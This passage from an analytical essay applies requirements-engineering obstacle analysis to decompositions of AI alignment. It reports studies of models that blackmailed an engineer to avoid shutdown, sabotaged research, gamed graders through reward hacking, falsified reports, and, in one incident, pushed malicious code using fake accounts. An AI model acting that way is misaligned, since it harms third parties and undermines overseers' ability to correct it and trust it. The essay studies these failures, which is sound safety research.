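- The developers correct a mistake in the base objective while customers are still using the old model. The model hasn't changed, but it no longer matches.

Nothing known about trained models rules these out, so the leftover case is possible and the three obstacles are not a complete set. We could add the four situations to the set, but this would only produce a new leftover case. To end the process, developers would need a counterpart to the extra property about wheels:

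Deployed ∧ (none of the listed obstacles occurs) ⇒ ObjectiveMatches.

No such property is known for any list of specific obstacles. Establishing one would require a theory that predicts which objective a given training process will produce and what can change it afterward. Brown and Young's method does part of this for small agents in mazes. Alrajeh and colleagues' tool can't supply the missing theory, because it searches only within the domain properties that engineers give it.

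An incomplete set of obstacles can still reveal missing subgoals. For example, the obstacle about later training suggests checking the model's aims after every update, which neither Hubinger's tree nor Demski's graph lists as a separate task. The hidden instruction suggests another subgoal, which is that the model keeps its objective when it reads text written by strangers.

### What to do about an obstacle

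Van Lamsweerde and Letier describe ways to eliminate obstacles, make them less common, or tolerate them. The ambulance examples below come from their work, and the AI examples are invented.

| Response | Ambulance dispatch | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken the goal | A mobilized ambulance reaches the scene unless it breaks down | The model's objective must match only on the kinds of task that training covered |
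| Reassign the goal | Crews, not the software, choose which ambulance to send | A person, not the model, decides whether to delete a customer's files |
| Prevent the obstacle | A device stops ambulances from leaving the station without an order | The developer doesn't let customers retrain the model |
| Reduce the obstacle | Ambulances work within one district, so crews get lost less often | The developer adds training cases in which the intended goal and its rivals conflict |
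| Tolerate the obstacle | If a mobilized ambulance gets lost, another one goes instead | A monitor stops the model when it starts to do harm, and engineers undo the damage |

Weakening a subgoal makes it easier to achieve, but the refinement is then incomplete unless another subgoal covers the cases that were dropped. If an ambulance has to arrive only when it doesn't break down, another subgoal must ensure that people get help when it does. Similarly, if a model's objective has to match only on familiar tasks, another subgoal must keep the model away from unfamiliar tasks or make it safe on them.

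A system that tolerates an obstacle can still achieve a higher goal when a subgoal fails. In Van Lamsweerde and Letier's mine example, the top goal is that no miner drowns, and one subgoal is to limit the flow of water into the mine. If too much water comes in, an alarm can still get the miners out before anyone drowns. Similarly, AI control can prevent harm when the subgoal of giving a model the right objective fails.

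Another option is to change the domain. At London's ambulance stations, a crew could take an order meant for another ambulance because the printed order included the incident's location. Van Lamsweerde and Letier suggest leaving the location off the order and showing it only on a terminal inside the assigned ambulance. An AI developer could similarly put the device that records rewards out of the model's reach, which would block the tampering that Turner describes.

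There may be several ways to prevent the same accident. By Leyman's calculations, the aircraft at Warsaw could have stopped on the runway if a different combination of wheels had triggered the braking systems, if the tires had not aquaplaned, or if the crew had stayed within Lufthansa's limits for airspeed and tailwind. Leyman therefore saw little point in naming a single cause. Engineers choose among such fixes by considering their cost and how likely and severe the obstacle is. Van Lamsweerde and Letier suggest choosing the fix that resolves more obstacles when two cost about the same.

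Every fix needs its own obstacle analysis. The order without a location is useless if the terminal breaks down, and a monitor may miss the harmful action it was meant to stop. A new subgoal may also conflict with an old one. Engineers repeat the analysis until they are willing to accept the obstacles that remain.

### Obstacles in a system that learns

Amel Bennaceur and colleagues applied obstacle analysis to machine learning in *From Failure to Alignment* (June 2026). Their framework, REAL (Requirements Engineering for mAchines that Learn – and Fail), starts from failures seen in tests. Engineers search for situations where a system violates its requirements, group the failures into obstacles, and then change the training data, the model, the surrounding system or the requirements.

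They demonstrated it on an automatic braking system in a driving simulator. An image-recognition model looked for pedestrians, and a conventional program applied the brakes when the model's confidence in a detection was high enough. The researchers wrote a grammar, a set of rules for combining types of pedestrian, behavior and surroundings into test scenarios. An evolutionary search then favored scenarios that led to collisions, late braking or unnecessary braking.

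The researchers counted a failure only if it occurred in conditions the system was supposed to handle. For example, they included fog at a setting of 50% but not extreme fog. This filter avoids work on unrealistic scenarios, but a failure can still hurt someone if the car encounters the excluded conditions. As with "moving on the runway", a narrower definition can remove a failure from the analysis without making it less dangerous.

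The original model detected adults fairly reliably when the weather and clothing contrast were fixed, but consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to trigger the brakes. It also had trouble with some clothing and backgrounds, and in fog it missed every child. Bennaceur and colleagues grouped these failures into three obstacles: small pedestrians, pedestrians who don't stand out, and poor visibility. They then tried several fixes.

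| Fix | Result |
|---|---|
| Use a larger recognition model | A standard accuracy score rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but the car still braked too late at short distances |
| Train further on 1,000 labeled examples of child pedestrians | Collisions in the scenarios that had failed fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather, and successful braking in 50% fog rose from 0% to 100% |
| Train further on 50 labeled failures | Confidence rose by less than 5%, and the failures with children and fog remained |
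| Brake gently at 30% confidence and fully above 85%, without retraining | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8%, or 2 of 25 runs |

Bennaceur and colleagues blame the larger model's late braking on its processing time, which rose from 5.62 to 7.22 milliseconds. The increase seems too small to explain the failures by itself, since a car traveling at 50 kilometers per hour covers only about 2 centimeters in 1.6 milliseconds. The 8% figure is also imprecise. With only 25 runs, a true collision rate as high as about 26% would be compatible with the result at the 95% confidence level.

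Whether a condition is an obstacle may depend on the system as well as the world. The original system failed when the pedestrian was a child, but after training on 1,000 more examples, the car stopped for children in the tested scenarios. After each retraining, engineers therefore have to check which old obstacles still apply and whether new ones have appeared.

The experiments weren't designed to show that REAL finds more failures or better fixes than another process would. The researchers grouped the failures mostly by hand and did not involve the people who would use or be affected by such a system. Further training on examples of what a model gets wrong is also a standard repair. REAL adds to this a record of which requirement each failure violates and which assumption about the world was false.

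Bennaceur and colleagues' search covers only combinations that the grammar allows, and they don't claim that it finds every failure. The reported experiments didn't include a pedestrian who falls over or a dog that runs into the road. Engineers can add these to the grammar, but somebody has to think of them first. The researchers also don't claim that repeated repairs will eventually leave no failures. An early adjustment to the model and its confidence thresholds, for instance, made the system miss fewer children but brake more often when nobody was in the way.

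## Do failures seen in trained models fit the categories?

Bennaceur and colleagues traced observed failures back to the requirements those failures violated. Researchers can test a decomposition of alignment in the same way. If the decomposition is complete, every failure should trace back to at least one failed subgoal or false assumption about the world.

Some failures won't match exactly one subgoal. A failure is uncovered if it happened even though every subgoal held and the assumptions were true. Such a failure is a real-life countermodel, so it proves the decomposition incomplete. A failure is overlapping if several subgoals failed together. The decomposition can still be complete in this case, but it leaves open which team should fix the problem. A failure is undetermined if its category depends on facts about the model that nobody knows. The decomposition may then be complete but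 useless for diagnosis.

The labels below are a new application of Demski's definitions of the two routes. The researchers who ran the experiments did not sort them this way.

### Shah's quiz

In 2023, Shah questioned whether anyone should sort failures this way. He had put two cases to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. In the first, developers train an AI system to write changes to a program. Human programmers always judge correctly whether a change is useful, and reward the system when they accept one. After deployment, the system imprisons people and makes them spend all day accepting useless changes. The second case is the same, except that the system was already planning this during training and wrote useful changes to win people's trust.

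Most of the researchers called the shorter case outer misalignment, and nearly all called the longer one inner misalignment. But the longer case is the shorter one with more information, so anyone sure that the longer case is inner should call the shorter one either inner or ambiguous. Shah concluded that a few failures, such as CoinRun's, are easy to sort but many are not.

Shah considered three ways to make the labels precise, and each leaves something open.

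- Compare what people want, what the reward function rewards, and what the system does. This requires knowing what reward the programmers would have given in situations that never came up in training. One reader replied that developers can often find out, but that a reward the system never received can't have shaped it.
- Check the feedback given in training. If it was bad, the failure is outer; if it was good and the system still misbehaved later, the failure is inner. But "good feedback" might mean rewarding good actions, or only good actions done for good reasons. With the stricter meaning, the longer case becomes an outer failure, because people rewarded work that was meant to deceive them.
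- Look for the main cause, as *Outer vs inner misalignment* proposes, and decide whether it was wrong rewards or the training method's inductive biases. Shah considered this an improvement, but many failures have no single main cause.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, replied that the labels still work when the reward depends only on a system's outward behavior. An outer failure then means the system received a reward for doing the wrong thing, or a penalty for doing the right thing. An inner failure means it received a reward for doing the right thing for the wrong reasons, or a penalty for doing the wrong thing for the right reasons. Both of Shah's cases are inner failures by this test, because nobody rewarded a bad change. Byrnes accepts that the labels lose their meaning once developers also reward or penalize a system's thoughts, and he thinks developers should do that.

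Shah agreed that this definition is meaningful but doubted that it would classify many real failures, since most will involve a mixture of outer and inner failure. If developers reward a few bad actions among thousands of good ones, someone has to decide how many rewarded bad actions make it an outer failure.

### When bad code leads to bad advice

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a small set of 6,000 examples. Each example paired a request for Python code with code that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

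Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect and found that it wasn't specific to code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and tested it on 44 unrelated prompts. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Training on correct answers in the same subjects didn't produce the effect, but reinforcement learning did when a grader rewarded inaccurate answers.

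On the objective-focused route, outer alignment failed, because people who ask for help with code don't want security flaws. Inner alignment may have failed too. If the model acquired the goal of harming its users, that goal would fit all the training examples. Whether it also agrees with the base objective depends on what that objective favors outside programming, which the examples don't show.

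On the generalization-focused route, on-distribution alignment failed because the model was already writing harmful code in training. Objective robustness also failed, at least in Demski's revised sense, because the model did not generalize acceptably, so the failure falls into both categories. By Byrnes's test, it counts only as an outer failure, because training favored the wrong behavior.

None of these labels explains why the damage spread so far. A developer who knew only that the training data rewarded insecure code might have expected nothing worse than insecure code. Wang and colleagues broke down the model's internal activity into about 2.1 million features and found ten that strongly controlled the misalignment. The most important corresponded to a "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models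 reduced their misalignment. The bad examples seem to have brought out a character that the model could already portray.

If so, the failure needed both bad training data and a tendency to generalize from bad answers to a bad character, and neither is obviously the main cause. Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and incorrect examples, and found that the amount of misalignment depended on the fraction that was incorrect, which is an example of Shah's problem of mixtures.

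Repairing a failure doesn't show which category it belongs to either. After the training on insecure code, 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment fully. They might have corrected a bad objective or restored the model's usual character.

### The same rewards with a different prompt

Bad behavior can also spread from reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by cheating. Højmark and colleagues cite a late 2025 Anthropic study as evidence that training on open reward hacking increases misaligned behavior elsewhere, because the model comes to treat the grader's approval as separate from doing the task. How far the behavior spreads may vary. Wang and colleagues found more deception and sabotage of oversight in a reward-hacking experiment on real coding tasks, but no broad misalignment.

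Anthropic's study also examined a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which researchers use the training prompt to tell the model that the cheating is acceptable, or even to ask for it. The model receives the same rewards for the same cheating, but is less likely to become misaligned in other situations.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that 90% of a model's attempts at coding tasks come from a habit of doing what the prompt asks, and 10% from a habit of passing the tests by any means. Honest attempts pass half the time, and cheating always passes. Each pass earns one point, and training reweights the habits in proportion to their average reward, as in the simplest case of the Price equation.

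| Training prompt | Reward for doing what the prompt asks | Reward for passing by any means | Share of "any means" after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the task properly | 0.5 | 1 | 78% |
| Any way of passing is fine | 1 | 1 | 10% |

With the strict prompt, only the "any means" habit cheats, so its odds relative to the other habit double each round, rising from 1:9 to 32:9 after five rounds. With the permissive prompt, both habits cheat and earn the same reward, so their relative odds don't change. If the developers later ask both models to solve a task properly, the one trained with the strict prompt will cheat far more often.

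The schemes differ on how to classify the training prompt. In Hubinger's scheme, outer alignment is a property of the objective. The scoring rule in the example doesn't change, so the difference between the two models would count as one of inner alignment or objective robustness. Wentworth includes the training environment in outer alignment, so the prompt belongs there too. By Byrnes's test, changing the prompt turns an outer failure into acceptable behavior, because a model that cheats with permission is not doing the wrong thing.

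On Demski's generalization-focused route, the prompt affects two subgoals. It improves on-distribution alignment by bringing the rewarded behavior closer to what people asked for, and it changes how the model generalizes to new situations. If one team worked on the reward function and another on generalization, each could assume the other was responsible for the prompt's wording.

Højmark and colleagues call inoculation prompting a partial remedy that can still lead to unwanted generalization. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment, so that it appears only when a contextual trigger is present. A developer who tests the model without that trigger could conclude that objective robustness holds when it doesn't.

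### What does a reward-seeker want?

When a model does what its grader rewards, it is hard to tell what goal the model is pursuing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a late version of o3 from the run without safety training. The model answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number and the prompt also contained stray text describing a grader that rewards even numbers.

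The main experiments gave copies of a model opposite beliefs about the grader. A model that learns its grader likes a certain style of code may adopt that style because it assumes users like it too. To rule out this innocent explanation, the invented documents also described users, or another authority, as preferring the opposite style, so the model couldn't please both.

To check the method, they trained three other models, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. The o3 result, described earlier for broken promises, also held in a test where the model faced negative consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The late version's honesty again depended much more than the early version's on what it believed the grader rewarded.

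Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values high scores for their own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. The categories distinguish these two cases. The labels below assume that the graders in training rewarded only what the developers intended.

| What is behind the behavior | Objective-focused route | Generalization-focused route |
|---|---|---|
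| The model wants high scores for their own sake | Outer alignment fails if the base objective is the recorded score; inner alignment fails if it is the task that the score is meant to measure | Objective robustness fails |
| The model wants something else and uses high scores to protect it | Inner alignment fails | Objective robustness fails |
| The model has a habit of fitting its answers to the grader but no overall goal | Inner alignment fails, because there is no mesa-objective | Objective robustness fails |

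The classification in the first row depends on how the base objective is defined, as well as on facts about the model. If the base objective is the recorded score, the goal of a model that seeks that score matches it exactly, but the objective isn't outer aligned if tampering with the grader earns the highest score. If the base objective is instead the task that the score is meant to measure, the objective is fine and the model has the wrong goal.

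The objective-focused route therefore leaves the failure's category undetermined, even with a fixed definition. The generalization-focused route puts the failure in the same category in every row, but only because it doesn't distinguish between the causes. That difference could matter a great deal when the model is used, because a model that is protecting another goal has no reason to please graders who can no longer affect it.

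The assumption about the graders may also be false. If some of them rewarded cheating, on-distribution alignment failed too, and the failure counts as overlapping. OpenAI could check its training records for this, but outsiders can't.

Reading the model's written reasoning wouldn't reliably reveal its goal. In tests for reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%. Their method of instilling opposite beliefs might help identify the goal. Researchers could train one copy to believe that high scores protect it from modification and another to believe that they don't. If only the first copy followed the grader, it would probably be using scores as a means to something else.

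### Good behavior with and without reasons

In tests set in fictional companies, earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research, or framed someone for a crime. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic tried to fix these behaviors in Claude Sonnet 4 with several kinds of training data (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026).

| Additional training data | Amount | Rate of misaligned behavior in the tests |
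|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which an AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only discusses it, so these examples were much less like the tests. They worked as well as a dataset 28 times as large about AI agents in trouble, and the model trained on them also did better in a separate automated audit covering many kinds of misbehavior. Training on examples of good behavior close to the tests reduced misalignment in the tests but not in separate audits.

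The quality of the explanations seems to have been crucial. In the last step of producing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the rate in the tests was 19%, barely better than with no additional training.

On the generalization-focused route, the failure to generalize from the tests to the audits is clearly a failure of objective robustness, because the model learned to behave better only in the situations it trained on. The answer on the objective-focused route again depends on whether the model had a goal, and which one.

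Shah's question about good feedback also affects how to classify this failure. Both sets of dilemma examples showed an AI doing the right thing, but one led to a misalignment rate about five times as high as the other. If good feedback only has to favor the right actions, both sets were good, and the 15% rate is a failure of generalization. If it also has to favor the right reasons, the set without reasons was deficient, and the failure is partly outer. Byrnes's labels fit this case poorly because the examples taught the reasons as well as the actions.

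Kutasov and colleagues also considered three explanations for the original misbehavior. Anthropic's training in good behavior might have accidentally rewarded it, the model might have generalized badly from training in other skills, or its safety training might have had gaps. They favor the last explanation. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, so in an unfamiliar role as an agent, the model may have fallen back on patterns from its pretraining text. Much of the fiction in that text shows AI behaving badly. Two findings support this explanation. The model misbehaved more when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude, and training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the misbehavior.

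Their evidence against bad generalization from training in other skills is weaker. They argue that further reinforcement learning improved alignment. But the experiment where they tracked this used only environments meant to teach harmless behavior, so it was a poor test of whether training in coding or other skills damages alignment.

Even if the gap explanation is right, it doesn't place the failure under a single subgoal. A language model first learns to predict text and later learns to behave as an assistant. The text-prediction objective may reward predicting that a fictional AI will resort to blackmail, so the failure is an outer one relative to that objective. Relative to the safety training, which rewarded good behavior in conversations, it is a failure to generalize. Models like Claude learn from several objectives in turn, but definitions that refer to "the base objective" assume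 there is only one.

### An attack on a real software project

In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested AI agents by asking them to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network, and deliberately gave them internet access. According to AISI (2026), in the most serious case Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attack failed, and AISI knows of no harm to anyone.

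According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of its 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. The safeguards Anthropic uses in its generally available models were switched off.

At least three explanations are possible, each with a different label.

| Possible explanation | Objective-focused route | Generalization-focused route |
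|---|---|---|
| The model wrongly concluded that the people were simulated, and would otherwise have left them alone | Inner robustness fails | Capability robustness fails |
| Training had rewarded it for finishing tasks at other people's expense | Outer alignment fails | On-distribution alignment fails |
| Training had rewarded only acceptable methods, but the model came to value finishing the task above all | Inner alignment fails | Objective robustness fails |

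In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, although the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5.

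AISI also told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, but this did not make it less likely to attack. So either a mistaken belief about the target did not cause the attacks, or the information did not correct that belief.

The second possibility is hard to rule out, because a model in a test may suspect that statements in its prompt are part of the test. Partly for this reason, Højmark and colleagues changed o3's beliefs through training rather than through the prompt, and the same technique could help here. If a model trained to believe that such people are real still attacked them as often, the mistaken-belief explanation would be much less plausible.

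The model's answers to direct questions also don't prove that it knowingly did harm. It could evidently reach the right conclusion when asked, but it may not have applied it in the middle of a long task, as sometimes happens with people. The evidence makes an honest mistake less likely but doesn't rule it out. It also doesn't distinguish between the other two explanations, which depend on what Anthropic's training rewarded. For now, the failure can't be classified on either route.

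Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions that the situation may be simulated. This makes sense, because a developer can tell that something went wrong without knowing which subgoal failed.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains this. If the newer models behave well only because they recognize a test, their objective robustness may be no better than that of earlier models.

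### Looking for a failure that no category covers

Some causes of the July incident lay outside the model. Cyber Daily reported that AISI had set up the tasks incorrectly, so that they had no apparent solution, and had wrongly assumed that it didn't need to tell the models not to manipulate people. No subgoal on either of Demski's routes covers how testers set up a task or whether a test computer can reach the internet.

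Hubinger's top goal still covers the incident. The goal is that the system take no action people would judge bad, and a system that attacks a stranger when its task has no solution fails it through its own behavior. But AISI also has the broader goal that nobody outside a test gets hurt. A refinement of that goal needs a subgoal for the test environment, which AISI now says must prevent harm however the models behave.

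None of these experiments produced a failure that clearly fell outside the categories. This is weak evidence that the decompositions are complete, because recognizing such a failure would require confirming that every subgoal was met, and nobody can yet do this for inner alignment in a large language model. Whenever such a model misbehaves, a defender of the objective-focused route can suggest that its mesa-objective was wrong, and critics cannot prove otherwise.

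One of Shah's readers suggested a case that fits neither bad feedback nor bad generalization: a superintelligent system receives good feedback and never encounters a new kind of situation, but causes a catastrophe during training. Shah replied that everything before the system begins to carry out its plan can count as training and everything after that as a new situation, which makes the catastrophe a failure to generalize. He admitted that this name would be misleading if the later situations were identical to earlier ones. The reply preserves the claim that the categories cover every failure, but it gives developers no difference between the situations to look for.

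Harm that several systems cause together is a better candidate for a failure outside the categories. Suppose two hospitals each use an AI agent to order oxygen. Both agents see signs of a shortage and order an extra week's supply, as a careful manager would. The two orders empty the supplier's warehouse, and a third hospital runs out. Judged by what it could have known, neither agent did anything wrong, and every subgoal may have held for both. A decomposition meant to ensure that AI systems cause no serious harm has still failed, and it needs a subgoal about how the agents affect one another, although a decomposition meant to ensure only that each agent acts acceptably has not failed.

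## How can competing decompositions be compared?

The failures seen in trained models haven't ruled out any of the main decompositions, so choosing between them requires other criteria. Completeness is an obvious requirement, but John Wentworth argued in a comment on Demski's graph that it isn't enough because a complete set of necessary subgoals is always a decomposition but usually not a good one.

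### Parts that people can work on separately

Wentworth's standard is that each subproblem should involve only a few components of the system, ideally one. In today's machine learning, the main components are the training objective, the training data or environment, the training algorithm, the architecture (how the model's parameters fit together) and the parameters' starting values. Ideally, outer alignment would depend only on the objective, and inner alignment only on the algorithm, the architecture and the starting values. Wentworth noted that even with this division, some awkward problems would have to be dealt with separately, such as how an objective can refer to the things people care about.

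The aim is to spare research groups the trouble programmers have when several edit the same code at once. Demski's subgoals don't achieve this. For example, whether a CoinRun agent generalizes acceptably depends on every component in the list. A team that adds new levels to improve generalization also changes the training distribution, so the team responsible for good behavior in training has to recheck its results.

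Demski agreed that a division of Wentworth's kind would be better, but defended looser ones. In Demski's view, a method that achieves objective robustness is worth having even if it doesn't fit with anyone's solution to the other subproblems, because it proves that objective robustness is possible and may suggest other ways to achieve it. Demski's example was Garrabrant's logical induction, whose parts don't match the subproblems that led to it.

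Wentworth and Demski have different stages of the work in mind. Researchers who don't yet know how to solve any of the subproblems can learn from solutions that don't fit together, but a company about to release a model can't rely on such solutions.

### Six criteria

The following criteria combine the tests from requirements engineering with Wentworth's standard. They are a proposal, not an established method.

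- Domain properties: Completeness depends on what developers assume about the world, so the assumptions should be plausible. Counting them is a poor guide, because anyone can join two assumptions with "and" and call them one.
- Consistency: It must be possible for all the parts to hold together in a system that people actually use. Otherwise the guarantee applies to nothing.
- Avoidable parts: If a safe system can do without a subgoal, the effort spent on it may be wasted. Turner makes this complaint about outer alignment in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*.
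- Assignment and testing: Some team must be able to bring each subgoal about using components it controls, and some test must be able to show that the team has failed.
- Restated goals: A subgoal that repeats the goal makes completeness easy to prove but leaves the hard work undone.
- Partial success: No team will achieve its part perfectly, so it matters whether a small shortfall causes a small loss or a total one.

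### Goals that are met most of the time

If decompositions are compared by scoring each from 0 to 1 on every criterion and adding up the weighted scores, the scores and weights will be hard to test. *Reasoning about Partial Goal Satisfaction for Requirements and Design Engineering* (Letier and van Lamsweerde, 2004) raises this objection to comparing system designs in the same way. Even after a system is running, it is hard to check a claim that its design satisfies the goal of fast intervention to degree 0.7, or that quick mobilization deserves a weight of 3 and a nearby ambulance a weight of 5, because these numbers don't describe anything in the world.

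Letier and van Lamsweerde measure something observable instead. They give each goal one or more quality variables, whose values vary from case to case, and specify the set of cases. For the ambulance goal, the variable is the response time and the cases are all reported incidents. They also set a target, such as a response within 14 minutes in at least 95% of incidents. Equations link a goal's variables to those of its subgoals. For instance, the response time is the sum of the time taken to mobilize an ambulance, the expected driving time and any delay on the way.

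They used such equations to compare three designs for the London service, with plausible but invented estimates of the delays and errors. The government's targets were 50% of responses within 8 minutes and 95% within 14.

| Design | Within 8 minutes | Within 14 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Paper-based system | 30% | 84% |
| Software takes calls and allocates ambulances, and staff mobilize crews by radio | 47% | 93% |
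| Software also mobilizes the crews | 52% | 95% |

Only the third design meets both targets. It mobilizes crews 30 seconds faster on average, but without direct radio contact, staff take four minutes instead of two to notice that a mobilization has failed. Letier and van Lamsweerde also assumed that the design's records of free ambulances would be as accurate as the old system's, and that mobilizations would fail no more often. When they raised these error rates from 1–2% to 5–10%, the third design's results fell to 45% and 90%, below the second design's original figures. The best design therefore depends on whether automation causes more errors.

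Cailliau and van Lamsweerde extended this approach to obstacles. Experts estimate how often each specific obstacle occurs, and engineers use these estimates to calculate how often the goals above it fail. In an example from van Lamsweerde, an ambulance is outside its crew's familiar area in 20% of cases and its GPS is broken in 10%. When both happen, the crew gets lost 95% of the time. If the two conditions are independent, the crew gets lost in 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 1.9% of cases.

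With traffic jams and breakdowns included, a mobilized ambulance is late in 4.3% of cases. Failures elsewhere in the goal tree bring the top goal's success rate down to 92.8%, below the required 95%. If those other failures stay at their estimated rates, any two of getting lost, traffic jams and breakdowns would push the success rate below 95%, but no single one would. A team that checked these obstacles one at a time would therefore find nothing that needed fixing.

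### What imperfect parts can guarantee

Suppose that a decomposition of alignment has three subgoals, each of which holds in 95% of cases, and that its domain assumptions all hold in 90% of cases. If the refinement is complete, the goal can fail only when a subgoal or an assumption fails. The worst possibility is that these failures never coincide, so that their rates add up:

5% + 5% + 5% + 10% = 25%.

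The goal therefore holds in at least 75% of cases, regardless of how the failures are related. If the failures are independent, none occurs in 0.95<sup>3</sup> × 0.9, or about 77%, of cases. The goal may hold more often than in either calculation, because it can also hold by luck when a subgoal fails.

To guarantee the goal in 95% of cases, the four failure rates would have to total no more than 5%, or 1.25% each if they were equal. Combining two subgoals into one doesn't make either of them easier to achieve, so a decomposition with fewer parts isn't necessarily better. It may have the same failures, grouped into a larger part.

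An incomplete refinement does not guarantee the parent goal, even if every subgoal holds in every case. The ambulance, for example, stayed within all its limits and still arrived late.

Cailliau (2018), in *Software Requirements Engineering*, calls a refinement partial if the goal has a probability above 0 but below 1 when all the subgoals and domain properties hold. If this probability is known to be 90%, the guarantee in the example above is 0.9 × 75% = 67.5%. For alignment, this would require estimating how often a system that meets every subgoal still does harm, and there are no data for that estimate. Cailliau calls a refinement complete only if the probability is 1. In van Lamsweerde's overview, however, a probabilistic refinement is complete if the probability is above zero, so a set of subgoals that led to safety once in a million cases would be complete.

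Multiplying success rates can also mislead, because one event may cause several failures. In an example from Cailliau, a pool of used nuclear fuel needs fresh water, which requires a pump to start and a valve to open. Both need electricity, and the power is out in 4% of cases. If nothing else goes wrong, each device works 96% of the time, and multiplying these rates gives about 92%. But the pool actually gets water in 96% of cases, because the same power cut stops both devices.

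When one part is a backup for another and both can fail from the same cause, multiplying their failure probabilities underestimates the chance that both fail. Letier and van Lamsweerde found that their design for a mine used the same water sensor to start the pump and to raise the alarm if the pump failed. Suppose this sensor fails 1% of the time and is the only cause of failure in either part. Treating the pump and the alarm as independent gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that both fail, but the true chance is 1 in 100. An AI company might make the same mistake by using one copy of a model to monitor another, since both copies may overlook the same problem.

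A percentage means little until someone specifies what the cases are. For a subgoal about behavior, they can be the situations that a model encounters in use, so a rate of 95% means that one situation in 20 goes wrong. For inner alignment, a particular model may either have the right objective or not, so 95% would have to describe how many training runs produce the right objective, or how confident the developers are that one model has it. Developers have a chance to notice and correct errors when 5% of situations go wrong, but a model with a 5% chance of having the wrong objective could be pursuing that objective in everything it does.

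Averages can also hide a kind of case that a system handles particularly badly. Cailliau avoids this by defining a goal's satisfaction rate as the lowest rate in any state the system might be in. If a model behaved well in 99.9% of ordinary conversations but only 60% of long agentic tasks, its rate would be 60%, even if almost everyone used it for conversation.

### Four decompositions side by side

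The table below applies the six criteria to the two routes in Demski's graph, Wentworth's split, and DeepMind's risk areas. The entries are new judgments based on the published definitions and the countermodels already described. The table uses the revised generalization-focused route, which requires good behavior in training and acceptable behavior elsewhere. Wentworth's split consists of outer alignment, no generalization error, and full optimization. The table treats DeepMind's list as a goal tree with one subgoal for each area: misuse, misalignment, mistakes, and structural risks.

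| | Objective-focused route | Generalization-focused route | Wentworth's split | DeepMind's risk areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top goal | The system reliably does what people want | The system is useful in familiar conditions and never catastrophic | The system does what people want in deployment | AI causes no severe harm |
| Domain properties | Doubtful: small mismatches between goals must not add up to a bad policy, and capable systems with good goals must never cause disasters | None needed, because the two parts together restate the goal | None needed if every part holds exactly; otherwise, all the parts must allow the same margin of error | Plausible but unproved: every severe harm must fall into at least one area |
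| Consistency | Doubtful if the AI can tamper with its reward, because no reward may then be outer aligned | Good where stopping is safe, because a model can work in familiar situations and stop in others | Doubtful if the AI can tamper with its reward, because full optimization would then favor tampering | Good, but never using AI would also satisfy every part |
| Avoidable parts | Possibly outer alignment, as Turner argues, and inner alignment if the model has no mesa-objective | None, because one part provides usefulness and the other safety | Full optimization, because a model may be safe before it reaches the best possible score | None, because severe harm in any area violates the goal |
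| Assignment and testing | Weak: developers can't yet reliably read or set a large model's mesa-objective | Mixed: developers can test behavior in familiar situations but not in ones they haven't foreseen | Mixed: designing rewards and running training are fairly separate jobs, but the best possible score is often unknown | Mixed: a developer can work on misuse and misalignment, but structural risks often need new institutions |
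| Restated goals | Partly, if competence has to mean never causing a catastrophe | Yes: acceptable generalization is the safety half of the goal | Little: only outer alignment refers to what people want | Yes: each part repeats the goal for one kind of cause |
| Partial success | Poor: a goal that is almost right can favor a catastrophic policy | Good if errors are reversible, because fewer failures mean less harm | Uncertain: a policy just short of the best may be harmless or disastrous | Good: preventing misuse reduces harm even if the other areas don't improve |

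Each of the four decompositions has a drawback that comes with being complete. The objective-focused route needs doubtful assumptions, and Wentworth's split needs either perfect parts or an agreed margin of error. The other two, DeepMind's areas and acceptable generalization, restate their goals. This is less of a problem for DeepMind's areas, because they separate causes of harm that call for different methods. For example, a company can block criminal customers without knowing how to give a model the right objective. Acceptable generalization, by contrast, leaves nearly all the causes with one team.

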